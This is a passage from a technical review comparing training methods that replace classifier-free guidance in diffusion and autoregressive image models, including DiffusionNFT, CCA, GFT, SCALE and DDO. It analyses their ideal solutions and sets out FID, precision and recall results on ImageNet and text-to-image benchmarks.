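Without noise, $a(x_t)$ is $r$, so this is exactly the solution for reward $r$ with penalty weight $m/2$. With noise, the exponent contains the average of $r$ over the possible clean images, whereas adding noise to the tilted distribution would require the logarithm of the average of $e^{2r/m}$. DiffusionNFT therefore applies noise and tilt in the wrong order, as CFG does, and even a perfect model would generally not produce the solution to the reward problem.

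The penalty also applies to only one round at a time. The old model is a slowly moving average of the trained one, and no term in the loss keeps the model near its original state. In the ideal case, the tilts of successive rounds add up, so the final strength depends on both $m$ and the number of rounds.

Zheng and colleagues interpret CFG as an offline form of the same guidance, with the conditional and unconditional models as positive and negative signals. Their formula matches CFG in direction but not in strength (also an original calculation). If an image is good when it belongs to class $c$, and the old model is the unconditional one, the formula gives $p(c \mid x_t)(v^{c} - v^{u})$, but CFG has no factor $p(c \mid x_t)$. The reward in their formula is the classifier's probability, whereas guidance uses the logarithm of that probability.

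The main experiment starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without CFG and trains it on five rewards. The table's first three columns show scores on three of these rewards, and the last three show scores from other automatic raters. OCR measures how accurately the model draws text.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | HPS | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
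| CFG | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| FlowGRPO, trained for GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| DiffusionNFT, no guidance | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

FlowGRPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision. When both methods trained on GenEval alone, DiffusionNFT reached a score of 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while FlowGRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95 and also used CFG. Across four such comparisons, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster.

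In *DiffusionNFT*, rewards collapsed almost immediately without the part of the loss that learns from bad images. This collapse can't be predicted from the ideal solution, because an exact model of the good images alone would also have a higher expected reward than the old model. A shared optimum is therefore little evidence that training will reach it. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the same loss to generators that predict an average velocity, as MeanFlow does.

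Zheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can learn or replace what CFG does. Their results support "replace" more than "learn". The tuned model was trained directly on several of the measures, whereas CFG wasn't optimized for any of them, and the measures in the table don't capture variety. The gains on the three other raters suggest that the improvement isn't limited to the training rewards, but these raters also measure appearance or agreement with the prompt. Applying CFG to the tuned model would help show whether training had absorbed the effect of guidance. If it had, CFG should bring little further improvement.

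## Where do the trained and the guided distributions differ?

A guidance-free model can differ from the guided sampler it replaces because its loss has a different ideal solution, or because training never reaches that solution. Published scores reflect both causes without separating them. The ideal solutions are easier to compare because they follow from the losses alone.

### The ideal solutions

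The following classification is original, although most of its entries follow from results in earlier sections. It assumes unlimited capacity and data.

| Method | What the ideal model learns | What it then generates |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance distillation | The teacher's CFG prediction at scale $s$ | The teacher's guided output |
| GFT | The CFG prediction at $s = 1/\beta - 1$ | The guided output at that scale |
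| MG | The CFG prediction at $s = w/(1-w)$ | The guided output at the shifted scale |
| CCA, correct $\lambda$ for each condition | The likelihood of whole images at $s = 1/b$ | The tilted target |
| CCA, one $\lambda$ for all conditions | A compromise | In general, not the tilted target at any scale |
| Drifting | $(1+s)\,p(x \mid c) - s\,p(x)$ | That distribution, if it exists |

The last row, from *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), shows another possible solution for guidance. The generator learns from positive samples, which are real images of the requested class, and negative samples, which are its own images. Guidance replaces a share $\gamma$ of the negatives with real images of any class, which gives $s = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The solution extrapolates the densities themselves, whereas CFG extrapolates their logarithms. In the earlier example, images A, B and C get probabilities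 of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 at $s=1$, compared with 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077 in the tilted target. At $s=3$, C would need a probability of −0.4. The formula also gives negative values on ImageNet at any positive scale, because photographs of other classes have $p(x)$ above zero and $p(x \mid c)$ near zero. Training can then only approximate the solution. These calculations are also original to this report.

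The classification depends on the claim that CFG doesn't sample the tilted target. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and *Angle Domain Guidance* both make this claim for diffusion models. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), which is about autoregressive image models, calls the tilted interpretation "generally incorrect". Ramanan and Rajagopalan's statement that CFG replaces the conditional distribution with a tilted version of it is consistent with this claim, because they are describing the noisy images at each noise level, where the statement is correct.

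### Do CCA and CFG share a target?

In the CCA paper, Chen and colleagues say that CCA and guidance methods "all target at the same sampling distribution", and the GFT paper says the same of GFT and CFG. For token models, they argue that logits are unnormalised log-likelihoods, so extrapolating the logits should extrapolate the likelihood of the whole image. This overlooks the softmax, which normalises the result at every position. To sample the tilted target one token at a time, the model would need

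$$p_s(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c) \;\propto\; p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)\left(\frac{p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)}{p(x_k \mid x_{<k})}\right)^{s} V(x_{\le k})$$

In this original derivation, the factor $V$ depends on the tokens not yet generated. It is the likelihood ratio of those tokens, raised to the power $s$ and averaged over the conditional model's possible completions of the image. Token-wise CFG omits this factor.

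Calculating $V$ exactly would mean summing over every possible completion. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) guides discrete diffusion models one token at a time for a similar reason, because the exact normaliser for $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $N$ could have $N^L$ terms. LlamaGen's 256 tokens and 16,384 codebook entries would give about $10^{1079}$ terms. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) puts the look-ahead into the sampler. It weights each possible next token by a Q-function, the expected reward of the finished sequence if the model continues as usual, and shows that this is a weighted sum of guidance ratios for the possible outcomes.

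Token-wise CFG tilts too little in the earlier two-token example, but it can also tilt too much, as another original example shows. Suppose two classes are equally common. In class $c$, the first token is A or B with equal probability, and the second is always C. In the other class, the first token is A only 10% of the time, and the second is always D. Every finished image of class $c$ has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the tilted target keeps the probability of A at 0.50. But A is rarer than B across both classes, so token-wise CFG raises its probability to 0.70 at $s=1$ and 0.93 at $s=3$. The exact rule avoids this because, at $s=1$, $V$ is 1.2 after A and 2.8 after B, which cancels token-wise CFG's preference for A.

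ImageNet resembles this example because most of its photographs clearly belong to one class. If the models were accurate, ideal CCA would change the distribution very little, while token-wise CFG would favour tokens that reveal the class early. CCA doesn't have to calculate $V$, because its loss is computed on finished images, so training can adjust the first token's logits to account for what tends to follow. The claim that CCA and CFG share a target is true of the formula in both papers but not of the CFG sampler.

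### Ratios from images and ratios from models

CCA and CFG also obtain the likelihood ratio differently. CFG divides one of the network's predictions by another, so its ratio carries the model's errors. CCA avoids this by learning the ratio from real images, but its ideal solution still has errors because it multiplies the ratio by the likelihood under the reference model.

The difference between the trained and guided distributions matters most for broken images. Karras and colleagues found that the learned ratio falls as a point moves away from real data, so CFG makes such images less likely. CCA never trains on broken images, because even its mismatched pairs contain real photographs. Its loss therefore affects the probability of a broken image only through the requirement that all probabilities add up to one.

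As an original example, suppose the reference model gives 20% of its probability to broken images and is otherwise correct, and every real photograph has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. With $b = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the ideal model leaves the photographs' probabilities unchanged, so the broken images keep their 20%. With $\lambda = 995.5$, it raises every photograph's probability by a quarter, which leaves no probability for the broken images. This correction comes entirely from the small change in $\lambda$, not from the likelihood ratio.

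A distilled student copies a ratio that comes entirely from the teacher's predictions. GFT and MG lie between distillation and CCA, because their training targets combine the true noise added to real images with the network's unconditional prediction.

Errors in a model's ratio can build up over a long sequence. *NextStep-1* (2025) studies autoregressive models whose tokens are continuous vectors instead of codebook entries. These models sometimes produce grey patches under strong guidance, which the paper traces to small discrepancies between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Guidance magnifies these discrepancies until the mean and variance of the tokens drift. The mean and variance stayed stable at a scale labelled 1.5, which is $s=0.5$ if 1 means no guidance, and normalising each token kept them stable at every scale tested. A model that reproduced CFG perfectly would also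 reproduce the drift. CCA doesn't use the difference between the two predictions during sampling, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on discrete tokens.

### Why training misses the ideal solution

A network with limited capacity can't match its target everywhere, so the loss determines which errors it makes. *One-step Diffusion Models with $f$-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) compares two losses for one-step students of Stable Diffusion 1.5, both with a guided teacher. Sample images for a handful of prompts were more varied from the student trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence than from the one trained with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The guidance scale was 5 in the paper's convention, presumably $s=4$. At 8 in the same convention, training diverged with both losses.

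Short fine-tuning can leave guidance only partly learned. A diffusion student that learns the same fraction of the guidance offset at every noise level samples at a lower guidance scale. If the fraction depends on the noise level, the student behaves like CFG with a scale that varies during sampling, which no constant scale can reproduce (this argument is original). *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes samplers that vary the scale on purpose and notes that they don't explicitly aim at the tilted distribution. Some of these samplers weaken guidance in the noisiest steps to get more varied images.

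A student that learned guidance less well at high noise would have the same advantage by accident. *1.x-Distill* (2026), which trains few-step students, reports that strong teacher guidance on very noisy images pushes the student towards the most common kinds of image too early. Lowering the guidance scale at all noise levels removed too much detail, so the method varies the scale with the noise level. This improved variety significantly without reducing fidelity.

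A network that handles many guidance scales has to divide its capacity among them, and it seems to lose image quality rather than variety. In *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, giving MG's weight to the network as an input made FID slightly worse but barely changed recall, which went from 0.38 to 0.39 on DiT-B/2 and stayed at 0.38 on SiT-B/2.

The network may not follow the guidance rule at scales outside the range used in training. Jensen and Sadat trained a fully distilled DiT and their adapters for $s$ between 0 and 5, then sampled at scales outside this range. The distilled model failed completely, while the adapters still generated meaningful images. CFG's formula, by contrast, applies at any scale, though its images deteriorate when guidance is very strong.

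### Equal FID, different distributions

FID measures how far a model's images are from real ones, so two models can have the same FID and still be far from each other. One can even calculate how far. The square root of FID is a true distance between two Gaussians fitted to the feature vectors, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If two models have FIDs of $F_1$ and $F_2$, the FID between their own images satisfies

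$$\left(\sqrt{F_1} - \sqrt{F_2}\right)^2 \;\le\; F_{12} \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{F_1} + \sqrt{F_2}\right)^2$$

The distilled DiT and its guided teacher both have an FID of 2.11 against real images, but the FID between them could be anywhere from 0 to 8.44. The upper bound is close to unguided DiT's FID of 9.34 against real images. For LlamaGen-3B, the FID between the CCA and CFG versions could be anywhere from 0.03 to 9.7. These bounds were calculated for this report. Even an FID of zero between two models would show only that the features of their samples have the same mean and covariance.

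*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* provides an example with real models. Two versions of DiT-B/2 have the same FID, 9.66. One uses strong guidance and has an IS of 224.7, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.39. The other doesn't use the null token and has an IS of 174.4, a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.35.

Different distances can also rank models differently. The same paper reports sFID, a version of FID whose features keep more information about where things are in the image. On SiT-XL/2, MG has a much better FID than CFG (1.34 against 2.06) but a slightly worse sFID (4.58 against 4.49), although the paper's table lists the sFID change as a 2% improvement.

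Trade-off curves compare models at many settings, so they are more informative than a single FID. The strongest evidence that CCA resembles CFG is that their curves of FID against IS look similar. On VAR, Chen and colleagues found that CCA's curve is closer to standard CFG's than to that of VAR's usual sampler, whose guidance scale rises during sampling. They take the similar trade-offs as confirmation of the theory.

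But much simpler changes also raise fidelity and reduce variety. When Jensen and Sadat trained their DiT adapters with 50% dropout instead of none, keeping the same training target, precision rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and recall fell from 0.67 to 0.63, much as they do under stronger guidance. FID worsened only from 5.22 to 5.69. A similar trade-off is therefore weak evidence that two methods target the same distribution.

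### Precision and recall

The next table gives precision and recall for CFG and for the model trained to replace it. Numbers within each row are comparable, but different rows often come from different evaluations.

| Base model | Training method | CFG, precision / recall | Trained model, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Full distillation | 0.83 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Adapters | 0.83 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.68 |
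| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Adapters | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| SDXL | Adapters | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.52 |
| DiT-XL/2 | GFT | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | MG | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| SiT-XL/2 | MG | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| LlamaGen-3B | CCA | 0.81 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

The methods' ideal solutions don't explain how the trained and guided distributions differ. CCA and CFG have different ideal solutions, but their precision and recall on LlamaGen-3B are almost the same. MG should reproduce the guided output, yet it has by far the largest difference in recall. Tuning and training probably matter more here than what the models would learn in the limit.

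For VAR-d30, CCA has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.56. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* lists 0.82 and 0.60 for the guided model, which would mean that CCA loses more variety. But that paper lists an FID of 1.73 for the guided model, while the CCA paper gives 1.92, so the model was presumably sampled differently in the two papers.

MG's smaller models also differ from CFG, which normally lowers recall. As the guidance label rose from 1.25 to 2, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.39 on DiT-B/2 and from 0.38 to 0.40 on SiT-B/2, while precision also increased. These models trained only briefly, and their unguided versions have a recall of about 0.35, so poor image quality may have limited recall more than lack of variety did. The paper doesn't report whether applying CFG to the unguided versions also raises their recall.

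Jensen and Sadat report a better precision–recall trade-off for the adapters than for CFG. Guidance that is too weak at every noise level would therefore not fully explain the adapters' higher recall on DiT, because it would keep them on CFG's own precision–recall curve. Guidance that is weaker only at some noise levels could explain both the higher recall and the better trade-off.

The way they chose the adapter is another possible cause. They tested four designs on DiT:

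| Sampler | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 5.30 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Offset adapter, the one they chose | 5.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Positional-encoding adapter | 5.25 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Cross-attention adapter | 5.49 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gating adapter | 5.54 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The gating adapter matches CFG's precision and recall exactly but has the worst FID of the four. Jensen and Sadat chose the adapter with the lowest FID, so they may have passed over one that imitates the guided sampler more closely. That choice makes sense if the aim is good images, but it makes the comparison less informative about how well adapters can imitate CFG.

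### Variety among images for one prompt

Recall is computed over all the images together, so a text-to-image model can score well by covering a large collection of photographs and still draw nearly the same picture every time it gets a particular prompt. Detecting this requires generating several images per prompt and comparing them with each other. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) generates images from nine different starting noises per prompt and compares them in the feature space of DINOv3, a pretrained vision network.

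*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) uses a similar measure to test how guidance in the training target affects a student distilled from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The experiment changes only the guidance in the target for the first sampling interval, and the student always samples without CFG. The table's first column is based on the assumption that the paper's scale of 1 means no guidance. The DINO and LPIPS columns measure how much the images differ.

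| s in the target | DINO | LPIPS | CLIP score | FID, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3132 | 0.7441 | 0.3383 | 71.35 |
| 2 | 0.3060 | 0.7391 | 0.3395 | 71.54 |
| 4 | 0.2990 | 0.7332 | 0.3407 | 72.08 |
| 6 | 0.2951 | 0.7279 | 0.3405 | 72.47 |
| 9 | 0.2873 | 0.7230 | 0.3409 | 72.63 |

Variety falls at every step on both measures, so the student also reproduces the drop in variety that comes with guidance. Between the first and last rows, the DINO measure drops by 8%, while FID gets worse by less than 2%. All five runs use the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The table also omits the guided teacher, so it can't show whether the student loses more variety than CFG would.

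### Starting from the same noise

With a deterministic sampler, one can compare student and teacher image by image, because a perfect student turns the same noise into the same image as the teacher. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, gives a formal proof of this. Any difference means the student has not reproduced the guided output exactly, even if its image looks better.

Jensen and Sadat show pairs of adapter and CFG images from matching seeds for DiT, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They describe the adapters' images as similar in structure to CFG's and often more coherent, so the adapters reproduce CFG's images closely but not exactly. They didn't measure the differences. *DASH* (2026), which distils guided models into smaller ones, shows five images per class for teacher and student, also from matching seeds. It reports that the student keeps the teacher's class identity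 and spread on three datasets, but five images per class are too few to judge spread.

The sampler also matters. Jensen and Sadat trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on paths from the deterministic sampler DDIM, then used them with the stochastic sampler DDPM. FID rose from 21.09 to 22.15 and recall fell from 0.55 to 0.51. CFG's own output also depends on the sampler, so even a perfect student's output would probably change. Without a result for CFG under DDPM, one can't tell whether the adapters still matched CFG's output or introduced new errors.

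Chen and colleagues show images that LlamaGen-L and VAR-d24 generate with CCA ($\lambda = 10{,}000$) next to images they generate with CFG ($s = 3$). Comparing individual images for a match would be less informative here, because a single different token can change all the tokens after it.

### The missing test

Token models allow a much more direct comparison, because they give the exact likelihood of any image under both CCA and CFG. None of the papers on these training methods reports one. The test proposed here is original. Let $R$ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the pretrained model, and $L$ the sum of the logarithms of CFG's per-token normalisers. Relative to the pretrained conditional model, the log-likelihood of an image changes by

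$$\underbrace{sR - L}_{\text{token-wise CFG}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{sR - \log Z(c)}_{\text{tilted target}}$$

One could measure this change for a CCA model on many images and fit it as a combination of $R$, $L$ and a constant for each class. The coefficient of $L$ should be −1 if CCA has learned what CFG samples, and 0 if it has learned the tilted target. To test whether CCA's ratio comes from data, one could add a good classifier's log-probability of the label to the fit and check whether it predicts the change better than $R$ does.

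Averaging the difference between the CCA and CFG log-likelihoods over images sampled from the CCA model would also give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Each image needs three forward passes, so 50,000 images would take 150,000 passes, a small fraction of the computation for CCA's one epoch of fine-tuning.

Exact likelihoods take more computation with diffusion models, but one can generate images from the same noise with the student and with CFG at many scales. The scale whose images are closest to the student's is the student's effective scale, and the remaining distance is the part that no constant scale explains. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) uses a formal measure of the distance between the images that two deterministic samplers produce from the same noise. The paper applies it to students trained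 on teacher-generated images, but notes that it also suits other kinds of distillation. A distance of zero means that the distributions are equal, but a positive distance doesn't prove that they differ, because two samplers can produce the same set of images from different noises. One would therefore also need to measure the FID between the two sets and the variety of images for each prompt.

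## Can a guidance-free model do better than the guidance it replaces?

Perfectly trained distilled, GFT and MG models would reproduce CFG, including its distortions. In practice, such models sometimes score better than CFG, as MG did with an FID of 1.34 on SiT, but their losses only train them to match it. To train a model to do better than CFG, a loss must either use information that CFG lacks or have the model imitate a better sampler.

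SCALE and Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) get this information by comparing real images with images the model generates. In principle, this comparison can show where the model is wrong. CFG instead compares predictions with and without a label, so it changes even a perfect model's output.

### How SCALE works

Hur and colleagues start from a real image $x$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$. The network predicts a clean image $\hat{x}$ from $x_t$, and the program adds the same noise to this prediction:

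$$\tilde{x}_t = \alpha_t \hat{x} + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

They call $\tilde{x}_t$ a self-generated sample, but it is a one-step reconstruction of a real image, not an image sampled from pure noise. Self-contrastive guidance extrapolates from the prediction on the reconstruction through the prediction on the real image:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s_{\text{self}}\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t)\big)$$

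A sampler can't calculate this offset because it has no real image to start from, so SCALE teaches it to the network during training. It rearranges the formula as GFT does, with $\gamma = 1/(1+s_{\text{self}})$, and puts the result inside GFT's mixture:

$$\epsilon^{c} = \beta\,\Big[\gamma\,\epsilon^{*} + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\epsilon}^{s}\Big] + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon^{u}$$

Here $\epsilon^{*}$ is the prediction used for sampling, and $\tilde{\epsilon}^{s}$ is the network's guided prediction on the reconstruction, with self-contrast switched off. The loss is the squared difference between the whole mixture and the true noise, with stop-gradients on $\tilde{\epsilon}^{s}$ and $\epsilon^{u}$. When $\gamma = 1$, the method is the same as GFT. The network takes both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as inputs, so a user can adjust the two kinds of guidance separately while running only one pass per step.

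Because $\tilde{\epsilon}^{s}$ always uses $\gamma = 1$, the self-contrast the network has learned doesn't feed back into its own target, unlike guidance in MG. The unconditional pass that GFT already needs also supplies the reconstruction, so SCALE adds only one forward pass per update. On DiT-B/2, an update took 12% longer than in CFG training, twice GFT's overhead, and used no extra memory.

The nested mixture in SCALE amplifies errors more than GFT does, by this report's own calculation. If the references are exact and the mixture is off by $\delta$, the sampled prediction is off by $\delta/(\beta\gamma)$. At $s = 7.5$, the error is multiplied by 8.5 under GFT and by 34 under SCALE with $\gamma = 0.25$.

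### Mixing patches

An inaccurate network can produce a reconstruction far from the real image, and its predictions on such inputs are unreliable. SCALE therefore replaces only some patches of $x_t$ with patches from $\tilde{x}_t$, choosing each patch with 20% probability. This reduces the average squared distance from the real input to a fifth of what it would be if every patch were replaced. It also weakens the contrast, which would disappear if no patches were replaced.

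For token models, the program samples replacement tokens from the network's unconditional predictions. Patch mixing also works, but averaging two token indices does not, because the result is an unrelated codebook entry.

The benefit of mixing is less clear in the results. On LlamaGen-L, the best FID was 2.58 with 20% or 50% of the tokens replaced and 2.59 with all of them replaced. IS was higher at 20% (253.0) than at 50% (245.2) or 100% (245.9). On DiT-B/2, patch mixing gave an FID of 8.60, while averaging the two noisy images gave 8.67. Mixing may prevent failures on other models, but training on LlamaGen-L evidently worked without it.

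### What the theorem assumes

Hur and colleagues prove that an ideally trained diffusion network learns the average self-contrastive prediction for each $x_t$. Without labels or patch mixing, this is

$$-\sigma_t\left[\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t) - \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_t(\tilde{x}_t) \mid x_t\big]\right]$$

The proof assumes unlimited data and capacity, and a base prediction that matches the exact score at both the real and the reconstructed inputs. But a model with exact scores has no errors to correct. The theorem shows what a model learns from the loss, but not that the result is closer to the real distribution.

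A small original example shows that self-contrast changes the score even when the model is perfect. Suppose the only images are the numbers −1 and 1, equally likely, and the noise has variance 1. At $x_t = 0.5$, the best prediction of the clean image is 0.46 and the exact score is −0.04. The reconstruction is −0.04 if the real image was 1, which has probability 0.73, and 1.96 if it was −1. The probability-weighted average of the scores at these two points is −0.27. With $s_{\text{self}} = 1$, the guided score is $-0.04 + (-0.04 + 0.27) = 0.19$, which pushes the sample towards 1, the nearer image.

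Self-contrast estimates the model's error, as Hur and colleagues describe, but it also sharpens the scores because it moves the prediction away from an average over nearby points. Even a perfect model therefore gets a correction, except in special cases such as Gaussian data.

The practical version also contains some label guidance (another original derivation). It makes the reconstruction from the unconditional prediction, so if the model is exact, the average reconstruction for an image of class $c$ is

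$$x_t + \alpha_t\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t, c]\big)$$

The reference has moved from the average image of the class towards the average image of all classes. Moving away from the prediction at this point can strengthen the label again, so the two controls aren't fully independent.

### Results on ImageNet

The table compares SCALE with other methods on ImageNet at 256×256. The DiT models use 50 sampling steps.

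| Model | Method | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | CFG, two passes | 2.17 | 243.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | GFT | 1.99 | 266.6 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | SCALE | 1.87 | 268.0 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| LlamaGen-L | CFG, two passes | 3.07 | 256.0 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| LlamaGen-L | CCA | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| LlamaGen-L | GFT | 2.88 | 238.4 | – | – |
| LlamaGen-L | SCALE | 2.58 | 253.0 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

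SCALE has the best FID on both models, with no loss of recall. But Hur and colleagues chose or ran all the comparisons themselves. They re-evaluated CFG on DiT and quoted the FIDs of GFT and CCA from earlier papers. They report no repeated training runs.

The gain over GFT on DiT also includes the effect of extra training. SCALE started from a model already trained with GFT, because this worked slightly better. Continuing GFT for the same number of updates would show how much of the 0.12 improvement comes from self-contrast. On LlamaGen-L, Chen and colleagues had already reached an FID of 2.52 by training GFT from scratch, slightly better than the 2.58 SCALE reached by fine-tuning.

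The comparison on DiT-B/2 is fairer because both methods trained their models from scratch for 80 epochs. SCALE improved FID from 9.04 to 8.75 and IS from 166.6 to 169.9. These gains are small, but they don't depend on a GFT checkpoint.

Sampling settings affect the size of SCALE's lead. With DiT's original 250-step sampler, SCALE's FID was 2.10, compared with a published score of 2.27 for CFG. Discriminator guidance, which uses a separate network trained to tell real images from generated ones, has a published FID of 1.83 with this sampler, but needs three evaluations per step. With 50 steps, discriminator guidance had an FID of 2.14, and SCALE did better with a third of the evaluations.

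### The spiral example and text-to-image results

In the earlier spiral example, known as a Swiss roll, SCALE's samples stayed on the spiral and still reached the class boundaries, unlike those of GFT and distillation. Unguided samples scattered into the empty space between the arms.

All the guidance-free models used the same scale, but their guidance may not be equally strong, because the offsets that the scale multiplies can have different lengths. The example shows that the two kinds of guidance can distort a distribution differently, but a fairer comparison would choose scales that remove the same number of outliers.

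On DiT, lowering $\beta$ pushed images towards a standard view of their class and often changed their composition. Lowering $\gamma$ sharpened images and mostly kept their composition, but it couldn't fix an image that was already badly wrong. This fits the idea that self-contrast makes local corrections.

Hur and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, again starting from a GFT model. The guidance-free models in the table use a CFG scale of 7.5. PickScore, like HPS and ImageReward, predicts human preferences.

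| Method | FID | CLIP | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 15.12 | 0.314 | 20.56 | 0.252 | 0.06 |
| GFT | 12.50 | 0.321 | 20.50 | 0.248 | 0.02 |
| SCALE, γ = 0.8 | 12.83 | 0.324 | 20.58 | 0.253 | 0.18 |
| SCALE, γ = 0.25 | 16.52 | 0.324 | 20.73 | 0.261 | 0.30 |

At $\gamma = 0.8$, SCALE has a slightly worse FID than GFT but better scores on all three preference measures. Its PickScore and HPS are almost the same as distillation's. Stronger self-contrast improves the preference scores further but raises FID to 16.52. The table has no two-pass CFG result, so we can't tell from it whether SCALE beats CFG for text prompts.

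### Preference tuning with guidance built in

The DPO experiment described earlier for GFT also included SCALE. The researchers used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, and trained small add-on matrices for 10,000 updates. They kept $\gamma$ at 1 until sampling, as they did with $\beta$.

DPO barely helped the original model without guidance. SCALE alone matched GFT followed by DPO, and SCALE followed by DPO scored best on every measure. SCALE's fine-tuning processed about 12.8 million images and DPO about 1.3 million pairs (this report's arithmetic), so the match doesn't mean that the methods are equally efficient.

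DPO may help so little without guidance because of its data (this explanation is original to this report). Each pair contains two finished images from image generators, and the loss only teaches the model which one people prefer. The unguided model's worst images seldom appear in these pairs, so the loss does little to make them less likely. GFT and SCALE can make them less likely by building guidance into the model, and DPO can then teach the model preferences among better images.

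For a model that relies on guidance, this suggests building guidance in before preference tuning. It also means researchers who evaluate a tuned model should report whether they used guidance. But the loss doesn't guarantee that preferences learned at $\beta = \gamma = 1$ will carry over to lower values. They did here, presumably because the model uses the same weights at every setting.

The experiment tested one offline method with small add-ons, so it doesn't rule out replacing guidance with preference tuning. *DiffusionNFT*, for instance, reached high rewards without CFG.

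### DDO

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, compare real images with complete samples from a frozen copy of the model. They start from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator. If real and generated images are equally common, the best discriminator gives an image this probability of being real:

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

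Replacing the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$ with the trainable model $p_\theta$ turns the generator into its own discriminator. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}} \log \sigma\left(b \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}} \log \sigma\left(-b \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

At $b = \lambda = 1$, the ideal solution is the real distribution. For a class-conditional model, every probability also depends on the label. DDO's loss has the same form as CCA's, but its negative examples are generated images instead of real images with wrong labels, so it can penalise broken images directly. In the earlier example, where the model gives 20% of its probability to broken images, ideal DDO removes them all and raises the probability of every photograph by a quarter.

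Practical training uses much smaller values of $b$, typically 0.01 to 0.1, because image log-likelihoods are so large that the sigmoid would otherwise saturate. With a suitable $\lambda$, the ideal solution is then

$$p_\theta(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)^{1/b - 1}$$

This overshoots the real distribution in the direction that corrects the reference model. Zheng and colleagues compare the effect to guidance, but unlike the effect of CFG, it disappears if the reference model is exact.

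After each round of training, the best model becomes the next reference and generates new negative examples. Each round takes less than 1% of the pretraining iterations. Repeated rounds can improve the model only if each one stops well before its theoretical solution. An original calculation shows that, apart from normalisation, a fully converged round multiplies the error in every log-probability by $1 - 1/b$. At $b = 0.02$, this reverses the sign of the error and makes it 49 times as large.

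### Results of repeated rounds

The table shows FIDs on ImageNet. Unless marked otherwise, guidance means CFG.

| Model | Image size | No guidance | With guidance | DDO, one pass | DDO with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 64×64 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 0.97 | – |
| EDM2-L | 512×512 | 1.96 | 1.77 | 1.26 | 1.21 (autoguidance) |
| VAR-d16 | 256×256 | 11.33 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 2.54 |
| VAR-d30 | 256×256 | 4.74 | 1.92 | 1.79 | 1.73 |

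DDO without guidance beats CFG on all four models. On EDM2-S, it slightly beats autoguidance, which has an FID of 1.01. On VAR-d30, its FID of 1.79 is much better than CCA's 2.54. Adding guidance after DDO training still helps, particularly on the smaller VAR model. Guidance also helped when Chen and colleagues combined CCA with CFG on the smaller LlamaGen models.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether further ordinary training would have the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the extra training didn't improve FID, and it made FID worse when restarted without the optimiser's saved state. DDO improved FID in the same test, so extra training alone doesn't explain its first-round gain.

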